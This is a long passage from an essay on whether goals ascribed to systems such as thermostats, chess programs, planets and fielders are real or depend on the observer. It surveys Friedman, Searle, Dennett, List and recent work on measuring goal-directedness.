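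Friedman begins with the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, s = ½gt². A compact ball dropped from a roof falls almost exactly as if there were no air, although the air presses on it at about 15 pounds per square inch. The formula fails badly for a feather at the same pressure, and it also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the pressure is lower and the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth. So we have to find out where the formula works by comparing its predictions with what happens, not by asking how realistic the assumption is.

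Friedman then considers the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree sits where it would if it were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, knew the laws of optics and could move instantly to any free position. This correctly predicts that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Leaves do not try or know anything, but he replies that the hypothesis is only that they are positioned as if they did. He makes the same point about an expert billiard player, who plays as if he could solve the equations for the paths of the balls. We trust this description because someone who could not achieve much the same result would not be an expert.

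The argument rests on the fact that every useful theory leaves things out and is therefore false as a complete description. The omissions matter only if they make its predictions wrong, and we can find that out only by testing the predictions.

Though both theories predict successfully, Friedman prefers the theory that leaves grow better in sunlight to the theory that they seek it, because the first belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. He also explains, without appealing to the ascribed goal, why the as-if description works for the player and the firm. Poor players do not become experts, and firms that stray too far from maximising profit tend to go out of business.

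These explanations also help us predict where an ascribed goal will fail. The leaves' inability to move from place to place seems to affect where Friedman's hypothesis works, although he says it doesn't. If someone builds a high wall south of the tree in July, leaves that could move freely would rearrange themselves that day. Real leaves mostly stay on their twigs, and the tree changes shape over the following years. To predict this, we need to know how the leaves got there, not only that the goal has worked so far.

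### How a fielder catches a ball

In *As-If Behavioral Economics*, Berg and Gigerenzer (2010) object that economists often test as-if models by how well they fit known outcomes, and pay little attention to how people make choices. Their main example is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe choices between gambles. In this model, a person adjusts each payoff and its probability by a formula, multiplies each pair, adds up the results and takes the gamble with the highest total.

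A later version of the theory has five adjustable numbers. When researchers chose these numbers to fit 100 pairs of gambles, the model matched the majority's choice in 99 per cent of them. With numbers estimated in an earlier study, it predicted only 75 per cent of the majority choices. A rule with no adjustable numbers, which considers the features of the gambles one at a time, predicted 85 per cent. (Gigerenzer helped to develop this rule.)

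Friedman could accept both this criticism and Berg and Gigerenzer's complaint about circular explanations, since he judged theories by how well they predict, not how well they fit existing data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Economists have explained rejections by adding a dislike of unequal payoffs to the utility function. But if they infer the dislike from the rejections and then cite it to explain the same rejections, they have predicted nothing.

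A baseball player catching a high ball is a harder case for Friedman. In an as-if model like the one of his billiard player, the fielder calculates the landing point from the wind and the ball's speed and spin, and runs straight there. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that fielders often run backwards first and then forwards, and that even experts are bad at pointing to where a ball will land. According to Berg and Gigerenzer, fielders instead use the *gaze heuristic*. They wait until the ball is high, then run so that the angle at which they look up at it stays about the same.

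This works because, at a constant angle, the fielder's horizontal distance from the ball is proportional to its height above his eyes. At 60 degrees, a ball 26 metres above his eyes is 15 metres away horizontally, and a ball 2.6 metres above them is 1.5 metres away. The distance therefore shrinks as the ball comes down, and he ends up underneath it.

Both models predict that the fielder will catch the ball, but they differ on the path he will take and what would help him. A screen showing the wind speed might help if he calculates the landing point, whereas he needs good eyesight and fast legs if he uses the gaze heuristic.

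Friedman could reply that the first model just makes worse predictions. That is true, but we would not have found this out by counting catches. A model that predicts the outcome correctly can still be wrong about other things, and we know which of these to test if we know the process. Berg and Gigerenzer's objection does not count against the goal, since the fielder is trying to catch the ball in both models. They refute the idea that he contains a planner that calculates where to go.

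### A thirsty lawn

The philosopher John Searle holds that even perfect predictions would not settle the main question. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares three statements. If he says "I am thirsty", he ascribes a real mental state to himself. If he says that his lawn is thirsty, he means only that it lacks water, as he does when he is thirsty. If he says that a French sentence means "I am very thirsty", the meaning is real, but the sentence has it only because people use it that way.

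Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean being about something, as a desire for water is about water. Searle calls the intentionality of his own thirst *intrinsic* and that of a French sentence about thirst *derived*. A lawn described as thirsty has only *as-if* intentionality, which in his view is not a kind of intentionality.

Searle argues against relying on behaviour by imagining a factory where engineers build conscious robots because these do more delicate work than unconscious ones. The robots turn out to be miserable, so the engineers design unconscious replacements that respond to every input in exactly the same way. If such replacements are possible, behaviour cannot guarantee a mind. Searle thinks a literal desire is a state of a mind, so behaviour cannot guarantee a literal desire either.

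Searle had used a similar argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers could be perfect, but he would understand none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that a machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain.

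A critic can deny that the robots with identical behaviour are possible, or that they would differ in what they want. Searle's only support for the story is his intuition that it makes sense. He does answer the charge that his view makes minds undetectable. He is sure his dog feels thirst because its behaviour resembles his own, as do the eyes, ears and skin that help produce it. If scientists found the cause of consciousness in people, they could look for it in snakes and mites. However, this gives sufficient but not necessary conditions for having a mind, and Searle admits he cannot prove his computer unconscious. His view therefore gives us no test for a machine built unlike any animal.

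Searle often used the thermostat as his target. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that it was too hot, too cold, or just right. Searle thought this was exaggerated. McCarthy replied elsewhere that he ascribed beliefs only to machines for which such talk is useful. For example, a child who is told that a candle under the thermostat will "fool" it understands at once what will happen.

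Searle's distinction leaves open whether an as-if goal is useful as an explanation. On his view, "the lawn is thirsty" and "the chess computer is trying to win" are both figurative. We can replace the first with "the lawn is dry" and lose nothing, but if we replace the second with a description of the computer's circuits, we can no longer easily predict what it will do next.

### A machine that looks up its answers

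In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves intelligently by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

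Nobody could build this machine, because the list would be too long. If the judge chose from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ endings, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that converses well for an hour must therefore produce its answers by a method that needs less storage. This is a good reason to treat conversation as evidence of intelligence in practice, but it does not refute Block's claim, which is only that the behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence.

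Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, more than 400 trillion positions. A program could store a winning move for each position that has one and look it up during a game. Another program could search through lines of play and happen to choose the same moves. The two programs have the same policy, so any measure that uses only the policy must give them the same score, and "it is trying to win" predicts both equally well.

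The goal of winning explains the two programs' moves in different ways. The searching program moves its rook because it has compared that move with others and found that it leads to checkmate. The table program compares nothing when it plays, and moves its rook because that move is stored for the position. To explain why the move is stored, we have to mention the search that produced the table, so the goal helps to explain the table.

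Suppose we want both programs to lose as quickly as possible. In the searching program, we can reverse the sign of the number it assigns to a win, but in the table program we have to replace the stored moves one by one. So only the searching program has a part that corresponds to its goal. Block's argument therefore gives us a reason to look inside a system even when we can predict its behaviour. It does not support Searle's stronger claim that the searching program also lacks a goal.

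### Why Jonas and Dretske deny that thermostats act

McGregor and colleagues mention the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske among those who deny that thermostats are agents. The two had different reasons.

In 1953 Jonas responded to the founders of cybernetics, who counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because it uses signals from the target to correct its course. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but hitting the ship doesn't matter to it. An animal also connects what it senses with what it does, but it has needs as well. It must keep replacing the material of its body, and it dies if it fails to find food. Jonas held that things can matter only to a being with such needs, and that something to which nothing matters can move but cannot act.

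Jonas's argument identifies a real difference between a thermostat and a mouse, but we don't need that difference to explain what each does. Suppose a thermostat is moved from a heated office to a hut where frost would destroy it. It now has to heat the hut to survive, but it works just as it did before. Jonas could reply that, unlike the mouse, it still does not rebuild itself. That is true, but it concerns who benefits from the behaviour, so we can ignore it when explaining why the heater came on.

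Dretske asks why an internal state has the effects it has. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room cools, so its shape carries information about the temperature. Its bending also closes the switch. But the strip controls the switch because an engineer who knew that it bends with temperature connected the two. In Dretske's view, the information explains why the engineer connected them, and the thermostat itself does not act for a reason.

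By contrast, a bird that eats a monarch butterfly and becomes ill afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. An internal state that indicates monarchs now causes the bird to turn away, and it acquired this effect because of what it indicated when the bird fell ill. The information therefore explains the behaviour through the bird's own history, without a designer. Dretske counts the bird's avoidance as action, but he does not count behaviour that natural selection has fixed in advance, such as a plant's response to the seasons.

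Dretske's test is clearer than Jonas's, and a machine could pass it. A thermostat that learns from experience how early to start heating a particular house goes through at least one step of the process Dretske requires. But suppose the manufacturer copies its memory into a second thermostat for an identical house next door. The two would respond identically to every reading and work the same way inside, yet Dretske would have to say that only the first has reasons of its own. His test is about how a system came to have its goal, which matters if we ask whose goal it is but does not help us predict what either thermostat will do.

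### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett rejected the idea that a machine's goals are second-rate because they come from its makers. His argument in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) uses a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and the machine delivers a drink. A metal disc of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we naturally say the machine has mistaken the disc for a quarter.

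Now the owner ships the machine, unaltered, to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same size and weight. Once people have installed it to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, state Q indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter that triggers it causes a mistake. What the state means depends on what people have selected the machine to do. Dennett holds that nothing deeper inside the machine makes one interpretation correct.

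Dennett argues that if a machine's goals are only derived because they come from its designer, then human goals are derived too. In his thought experiment, someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot would have to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not foresee, but its goals would derive from the builder's. According to Dennett, natural selection built people in a similar way, as machines that preserve genes. Natural selection has no intentions, so he concludes that real purposes can come from a process that has none.

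Searle calls the meaning of a French sentence derived because it comes from speakers who already mean something. Natural selection doesn't mean anything by what it produces, so the meaning of human thoughts cannot be derived in this sense. Dennett's argument works better as a challenge. If human goals can be real despite originating in natural selection, having a designer does not in itself prevent a machine from having real goals.

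A thirsty man moved to Panama would still feel thirsty, even though moving the vending machine there changes what counts as a mistake. The example therefore does not show that people and machines are alike in every relevant way, and Searle can accept what Dennett says about the machine while insisting that conscious thirst is a further fact. In his review of Searle's book (1993), Dennett calls Searle's view of consciousness "highly idiosyncratic". The vending machine cannot settle their disagreement about consciousness, because neither of them thinks the machine is conscious.

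The example also shows that some changes of goal tell us little about behaviour. The machine responds to every coin in Panama just as it did in America. The new goal lets us predict that the owner will call a mechanic if the machine starts rejecting quarter-balboas, but it doesn't let us predict anything new about the machine.

### Agency as something explanations need

Christian List takes a middle position in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). He agrees with Dennett that we should ask whether a system is well explained as an agent, but adds that agency can be real and not just a matter of how an observer sees the system. Physicists believe in electromagnetism because their best explanations need it. In the same way, if our best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone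 can drive but is not the ability itself.

For people, he thinks that the evidence is strong. Economists, historians and political scientists all explain what people do by their goals and choices, and nobody knows how to replace these explanations with accounts of neurons. He also thinks that a mental state can cause an action in a way that a detailed physical state does not. For a state to be the cause that makes the difference, two things must be true:

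1. Without the state, the person would not have performed the action.
2. With the same state in other, similar circumstances, the person would still have performed it.

List would not have raised his arm if he had not intended to vote yes, but he would still have raised it if one neuron had fired slightly later. His intention therefore passes the first test, and the exact state of his brain fails it.

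We can apply these tests to the earlier examples. The searching program would not have played the winning move if it had assigned its highest value to losing, but it would still have played it if its code had been stored elsewhere in memory. The move therefore depends on the program's goal rather than its exact electrical state. The table program has no single stored goal on which its moves depend in this way. A digital thermostat also passes, since changing its stored target from 21 to 18 degrees can stop it from heating a room at 20.

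List nevertheless denies that thermostats and simple chess computers are choice-making agents. We can describe a chess computer as a system that moves from each position to exactly one other, and a thermostat as a mechanical device. As with Dennett's lectern, we should not ascribe agency if we can explain the system equally well without it.

This is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess computer. To state which position follows which, we need either an enormous table or a rule such as "choose the move with the highest value", which refers to the options and the computer's objective. List concedes in a footnote that such a rule may not have eliminated choice from the explanation. He also says that AI systems may qualify if they are so complex that explaining them without goals is infeasible in practice. According to Dennett, the best chess computers already met that condition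 by 1971.

### Options in a deterministic system

List argues that a system can have options even if its state and inputs fix what it will do, because whether something is possible depends on how much of the system's state we hold fixed. Suppose a driverless car is at a junction, its goal is to get home quickly, and its route planner estimates 12 minutes by either road. The planner breaks ties with an internal counter, turning left if the counter is even and right if it is odd.

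| What we hold fixed | What the car can do next |
|---|---|
| Goal, location and estimated times | Turn left or right |
| The whole state of the program, with the counter at 7,306 | Turn left |

List calls the first the macro-level and the second the micro-level. He argues that if the macro-level best explains what an agent does, the agent's options at that level are real, even though the micro-level is deterministic. This is a claim about two descriptions of one system. The mathematics is correct, since several micro-states can share a macro-state and later lead to different macro-states.

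But the same is true of dice. If we know only that someone has thrown a die, six results are possible, even if the laws of mechanics fix which one occurs. No one thinks the die has options. List therefore needs his other conditions, and he does not claim that openness alone amounts to choice.

A second difficulty arises when one option is clearly better. If the left road takes 11 minutes and the right road 15, and the planner always picks the faster one, then its goal and estimates determine the turn. The macro-level is then as deterministic as the micro-level. List says that a predictable choice is still a choice. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, because he always does, but he says he could order wine. That is plausible if "could" means that he would order wine if he wanted it. But it does not follow from the argument about levels, because his preferences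 are part of the macro-state.

It seems better to define a deterministic planner's options as the actions it compares. Before the car turns, the program estimates a time for each road. The car would have turned right if the estimate for the right road had been lower, which we can check by changing the map. In this sense the right turn was an option, although the car was certain to turn left. The comparison matters even though the program is deterministic, because its result determines which way the car turns.

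A simple thermostat has no options in this sense because it never estimates what would happen if it heated or if it idled, and the table program has none either. This definition establishes less than List wants, because it does not show that a planner has free will or deserves blame. But it does give "the system chose this action because of its goal" a literal, testable meaning without requiring consciousness or any gap in the laws of physics.

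### Does a planet want anything?

Physicists can describe the motion of a planet in a way that sounds like pursuit of a goal. Take any path that the planet might follow between two places in a given time. At each moment, subtract its potential energy V from its kinetic energy T, and add up the differences along the path. The total is called the *action*:

S = ∫ (T − V) dt.

According to the *principle of least action*, the planet follows a path that makes S stationary, which means that very small changes to the path make almost no difference to S.

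The sums are easier for a ball that someone throws straight up and catches two seconds later. Let the ball weigh one kilogram, and let gravity accelerate it at 10 metres per second squared. Consider paths on which its height after t seconds is a·t(2 − t), so that a is its greatest height in metres. Adding up T − V gives

S = (4a² − 40a)/3.

The action is −32 for a path that peaks at four metres, −33.3 for five and −32 for six. It is lowest at five metres, which is how high the ball actually goes. We could say that the ball behaves as if it had compared the possible paths and picked the one with the least action.

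Few people would say the ball or a planet wants anything, but it is not obvious why. The ascription is consistent with everything the planet does. It also meets Friedman's standard, because it predicts the planet's path as accurately as Newton's laws do. We also can't reject it for being long, since physicists value the principle partly because it expresses many laws briefly.

One problem is that the goal is badly defined. "Least action" is a misleading name, because over a long enough stretch of an orbit, some neighbouring paths have more action than the actual path and others have less. A path that makes the action S stationary also makes −S stationary, so "wants a small action" and "wants a large action" fit equally well. Adding to S any quantity that depends only on the path's endpoints also changes the total for every path between them by the same amount, so the same paths stay stationary.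 Potential-based shaping similarly changes an agent's rewards without changing its best policy.

Another problem is that the end of the path is not a target. To apply the principle, we have to specify both where the planet starts and where it ends. If a passing star pulls the planet off course, the planet follows a new path to a different endpoint, and S is stationary for that path too. A thermostat, by contrast, brings the room back to 21 degrees after someone opens a window.

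This still does not separate goals from ordinary physics, because a marble in a bowl returns to the bottom wherever we release it. But unlike the marble, which responds directly to the slope, the thermostat responds to a temperature reading, which a nearby candle can make wrong. The table compares the main tests on three deterministic systems.

| Test | Planet | Thermostat | Searching chess program |
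|---|---|---|---|
| The goal predicts behaviour (Friedman) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| False information can mislead it | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Explanations without a goal are worse (List) | Fails | Fails | Fails for List, but arguably passes |
| It compares alternatives | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| It has conscious states (Searle) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

List's test excludes the planet because "the planet wants its action to be stationary" predicts exactly what "its action is stationary" predicts. The test about false information is the weakest in the table that excludes the planet, and some very simple devices pass it. A mousetrap does, for example, because a pencil can set it off. Searle's test excludes every system in the table, so we can't use it to show why a goal is so much more useful for explaining a chess program than a planet.

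Neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* extends this style of explanation to brains, organisms and other things that persist. It says roughly that if a boundary separates a system from its surroundings, the system's internal states change as if they were reducing *free energy*, an upper limit on how surprising its sensory states are under a model of what causes them. Supporters of the principle interpret the internal states as beliefs. McGregor and colleagues note that supporters have done so even for non-biological systems, and that this work tends to look for one privileged set of beliefs for each system, tied to the surroundings where it is usually found. Critics dispute how many systems the mathematics covers and whether the boundaries exist independently of the scientist's model. Even if the mathematics holds for a system, a description that applies to stones as well as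 brains cannot by itself show that the brain has a goal, for the same reason that least action does not show that a planet has one.

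## Whether an ascribed goal depends on the observer

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. The Martians see only moving particles when they look at Wall Street, and they can calculate days in advance where the Dow Jones index will close without ascribing beliefs or desires to anyone. If a system has goals only when the intentional stance helps someone predict it, then people seem to have goals for one another but not for the Martians.

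Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. They can predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they don't see that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. The human overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone to bring the boss to dinner and pick up some wine, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every interaction along the route, including a near-collision five miles away. To him the human's success looks like magic. An audience member pointed out that the Martian could also calculate what the human would say.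 Dennett answered that the Martian would still be baffled that the human got it right with so little information.

These replies show that the pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it, but not that the Martian needs it. Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictions about it that we need.

### A scientist who has never heard of beliefs

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, object that the argument from magic proves too much. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, moment by moment, would be just as baffled by a person who sees a rock start rolling down a clear slope and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down, yet nobody needs to mention beliefs to explain that prediction. They therefore imagine a scientist who knows only physics but may also reason back from outcomes, and ask whether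 she would arrive at something like goals and beliefs.

In one thought experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. A small blob starts in front of the slope, and in over 90 per cent of trials it is under the ball's chute by the end of the five seconds. Suppose its top speed is two centimetres per second. In those trials, it must be within four centimetres of that chute after three seconds, because it has only two seconds left. The midline between the chutes is five centimetres from each, so the blob must already be on that chute's side. A scientist can predict this without knowing how the blob works.

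In a second experiment, a box closes around the slope after the ball's release, and a magnetic field inside it diverts the ball to the other chute. The box is lined with lead and hangs in a vacuum, so the scientist has good reason to think the field cannot affect the blob. She should therefore expect the blob to move as it would have without the field, towards the wrong chute. The situation without the field plays the role of a false belief, and ending up under the ball plays the role of a goal.

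This answer improves on Dennett's because it identifies physical facts that make such explanations work. The system must tend to bring about some outcome and keep behaving the same way when something it cannot detect prevents that outcome. A thermostat meets both conditions. If someone shuts off the gas, the thermostat still closes its switch when the room is cold.

But McGregor and Chrisley also require that reasoning back from the outcome be the most practical way to predict the system. If the ball always came out on the side it was released towards, the scientist could predict the blob directly from the release. The Martian never needs the outcome to make a prediction. The argument therefore shows only that an observer with limited abilities would reinvent goals. McGregor and Chrisley leave the role of the observer's limits to future research.

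### What an observer has to choose

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every observer, limited or not, must make choices before deciding whether a system is an agent. The paper takes an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to pursue that goal. Each condition requires a choice, and the paper calls the four choices together a *reference frame*. The argument is philosophical, with no formal proof. Formal measures let us calculate how much such choices matter.

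The goal we ascribe to a system can depend on where we draw its boundary. If we draw the boundary around a thermostat alone, a person who turns it down to 18 degrees at night has changed its goal. If we include the person, the goal may have been comfort at a reasonable cost all along. Suppose instead that a heater is controlled by a coin that a machine tosses every minute. If the machine is outside the boundary, the result of each toss is an input and the heater's response is deterministic, so by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, its policy is uniquely optimal for some goal. If the machine is inside the boundary and we cannot predict the tosses, the policy is random, and no goal makes it uniquely optimal.

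*Discovering Agents* (2022) describes a procedure for finding decisions in a causal model and notes that the results depend on which variables the model includes. If a thermostat's switch is the real decision but the model omits it, the procedure labels the heater as the decision instead.

The MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues adds up over decisions, so it also depends on how many actions we count. A thermostat that always takes the single best action scores one bit per reading, or 60 bits an hour if we count one reading a minute and 3,600 if we count one a second. A chess computer that makes 40 moves in an hour, with 35 legal moves each time, can score at most 205 bits. Which machine is more goal-directed therefore depends on how often we count the thermostat as acting. If we divide by the number of decisions, the chess computer can score higher at either rate, but whether to divide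 is also a choice.

A goal's measured advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. MEG's baseline is random guessing. If the thermostat's switch changes four times an hour, someone who expects it to stay as it is, with a small chance of a change each second, needs only about 45 bits to record its position every second for an hour. Against this baseline, the goal's advantage falls from 3,600 bits to about 45. Ruffini's gap likewise depends on what the null regulator does.

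Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. Whether the thermostat achieves its goal depends on the list of candidate goals. It succeeds perfectly if the list includes 20 degrees, but fails if the list contains only the 21 degrees shown on the dial.

Whether a system seems to lapse from its goal can depend on the observer's computing power. Suppose a thermostat briefly tests its heater at times chosen by a pseudo-random generator with a 40-bit seed. An observer who can try all trillion or so seeds can predict every test, while one who can't has to treat the tests as random lapses from the goal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of information that accounts for this difference. For an observer with computing time T, it uses the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within that time. The length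 of the program, called *epiplexity*, measures the structure that the observer can find, and the rest of the description counts as random. With a larger T, the tests may no longer count as random.

In the agent-or-device comparison, the probability that a system is an agent can depend on the programming language used to state its goal. Suppose that a goal that takes ℓ bits to state has a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ). For the earlier record of 100 thermostat readings, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 87 per cent if stating "keep the room near 21" takes two bits in the chosen language. If it takes eight bits, and the weight of the device description stays the same, the probability is 9 per cent.

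### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) concludes from a more general argument that there is no objective notion of complexity. In his framework, a fact is the set of situations in which it holds, and a *vocabulary* is the set of facts available for describing things. The complexity of a behaviour is the smallest number of these facts that together specify it.

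We can apply this to a room that is either cold or warm and a heater that is either on or off.

| Facts in the vocabulary | Facts needed for the thermostat | Facts needed for a heater stuck on |
|---|---|---|
| "The heater is on"; "if cold, it is on"; "if warm, it is off" | 2 | 1 |
| "The heater suits the room"; "if cold, it is on"; "if warm, it is on" | 1 | 2 |
| Every possible fact | 1 | 1 |

The last row illustrates his theorem. If the vocabulary contains every fact, each behaviour is itself a single fact, so all behaviours are equally simple. Counting bits instead of facts would not change this. The four situations form 16 possible sets, and we can name each set in four bits, so the thermostat takes as many bits as the stuck heater.

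However, his vocabularies are much weaker than programming languages because they can only join facts with "and", so one vocabulary often cannot define another's terms. His theorem therefore shows that simplicity depends on the vocabulary, but it does not refute the constant bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

He also proposes that simple descriptions are often useful because engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies that express widely useful constraints briefly. If he is right, "keep the room at 21 degrees" may seem simple because people have long needed to talk about warm rooms.

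### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits someone's model of it, not a property of the system alone. They argue separately against measures based on a system's behaviour and measures based on its internals.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to behavioural measures raise technical problems that, as they agree, are easy to fix. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, or if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, all its actions are equally good, and pursuing the goal looks the same as moving at random. MEG gives a score of zero in both cases, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence for a goal.

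It is harder to decide how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A thermostat's goal might be 21 degrees throughout the room or only at its sensor. We can distinguish these two by warming the sensor with a candle in a cold room and seeing whether the heating turns off. But no finite set of experiments can rule out every alternative, because some goals lead to different behavior only in situations nobody has tried.

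Another objection is that measures like MEG treat one system as the agent and everything else as its surroundings. This fails for two mice that watch each other, since one may turn away from the cheese as a bluff. To model them together, we have to assume in advance whether they are cooperating or competing, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Measuring a goal from a system's internals is difficult because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. For example, one thermostat may use a metal strip and another a stored number. A goal can also depend on the system's surroundings. A mouse may be searching for cheese even though it is aware only of looking for something yellow.

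Rajcic and Søgaard tested the internal approach by training up to 1,000 linear neural networks on one of two classification tasks. They then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not directly encode goals. One failed method is weak evidence for such a general claim, and they admit that the classifiers' biases may explain the failure. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, which used activations instead of weights, did detect differences in training. We can also change a system's contents and observe the effect, for example by changing the number stored in a digital thermostat and seeing what temperature the room settles at.

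Rajcic and Søgaard show that we cannot calculate a score without a model and some candidate goals, but their arguments do not show that the score is a matter of opinion once we have stated these. They also accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions.

### The comparison with velocity

The thermostat's score depends on the goal, the baseline and the number of readings, but once these are stated, it is the same whoever calculates it. This fits Dennett's view that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact. Speed is also relative but objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour along a train travelling at 100, anyone can check that her speed is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground.

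The comparison with speed only partly works. Physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and observers in all frames agree on some things, such as whether two trains collide. MacDermott and colleagues prove a more limited result for MEG: the score stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number except zero, so the units of utility do not matter. But no general rule converts a score for one boundary or set of variables into a score for another.

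Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If that worked, the choice would no longer be arbitrary.

### Are some frames better than others?

Switching programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, which is one reason to think that some conclusions hold in every frame. If one description's advantage grows steadily with the length of the record, it will eventually exceed any fixed difference between two languages. Describing chess moves using the goal of winning saves about 2.5 bits per move compared with a plain list, so after a million moves no ordinary change of language would hide the pattern.

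The thermostat's goal has a much smaller advantage over its switching rule, because both predict its behaviour perfectly. With three equally weighted candidate goals, the agent description is about log₂ T − 3.6 bits shorter after T readings. If two languages could differ by 1,000 bits, we would need more than 2^1,000 readings to be sure which description was shorter in both. If the devices include every program, the agent description can never be shorter by more than the length of an interpreter. We can therefore use the constant bound to show that behaviour has a pattern, but not that we should describe the pattern as a goal. Using only the languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable does not help, because rival decompositions have nearly the same length in them.

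Checking a description against a system's causal structure rules out more frames. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) accept a simplified description of a system only if it also gives the right results for the interventions it covers. They use this requirement to study when a group counts as a single agent.

In one simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. Jørgensen and colleagues changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. They compared the errors with those from predicting no change in pollution.

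| How each country decided | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| A rule that charges voters for their effect on others | 95% lower |
| The median vote | 89% lower |
| A citizen chosen at random | 9% higher |

Treating a country as an agent worked well or badly depending on how the country made decisions, although the researchers had also chosen the form of its utility function.

Anything counts as an agent under a constant utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose policy changes when some other mechanism in the model changes. They prove that no such agent can appear at a higher level if its parts never change their rules in response to other mechanisms and the higher-level description preserves every distinction among its inputs.

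If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat still closes the switch in a cold room, so it is not a non-trivial agent. If we include an installer who would rewire it, the combined system may be one. We can work out from the causal structure what each system would do, but we still have to choose which system to ask about.

Others look for a goal that comes from the system itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts machines, whose goals an outside observer usually specifies, with living organisations, whose most basic goal is to keep themselves going. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that observer-based accounts may give different results depending on how much agency the observer assumes, and proposes looking instead for laws specific to the agent at a coarse-grained level. These approaches may narrow the choice of goals for a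 bacterium, but someone still has to decide how coarse the description should be. Self-maintenance is also little help in identifying the goal of a chess computer, which does not keep itself going.

No amount of computing power is the correct one for an observer to have, but we can work out the range over which ascribing a goal improves a given prediction. This range seems to offer a better way to compare systems. For a falling stone, there is hardly any such range. Ascribing a goal to a thermostat helps people who cannot model the room in detail, and ascribing the goal of checkmate to a chess player built in the Game of Life helps anyone who cannot calculate every cell. The Martian has too much computing power to benefit in any of these cases, but can still calculate where each range ends. We have to specify what we want to predict, because the thermostat's goal does not help predict its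 next click.

### What would settle the question

Experiments can settle some disagreements between observers. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes how scientists from different fields view a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze. A control theorist sees feedback, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist may deny that the mould is an agent at all. Their models predict different responses to, for example, an unfamiliar disturbance. Hallgren treats agency as a choice of model and reports that each model works best in some contexts, but which one predicts best in a given context is still a matter of fact.

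If two observers agree on every prediction, including the results of interventions, no experiment can decide between the goals they ascribe, but a theorem might. It would need criteria for acceptable boundaries, languages, baselines and candidate goals, and those criteria could not be chosen to favor a particular answer. It would then have to show that every acceptable combination of these gives the same goal, or at least the same ranking of systems. If two acceptable combinations gave opposite rankings, that would prove that the ranking depends on the observer.

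The thermostat and the chess computer are nearly such a counterexample, because their order can change when we count readings by the second instead of by the minute, and neither choice is obviously wrong. A weaker theorem could still hold for systems that differ more, such as a stone and a chess computer.

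## Whether an as-if goal predicts behaviour in new situations

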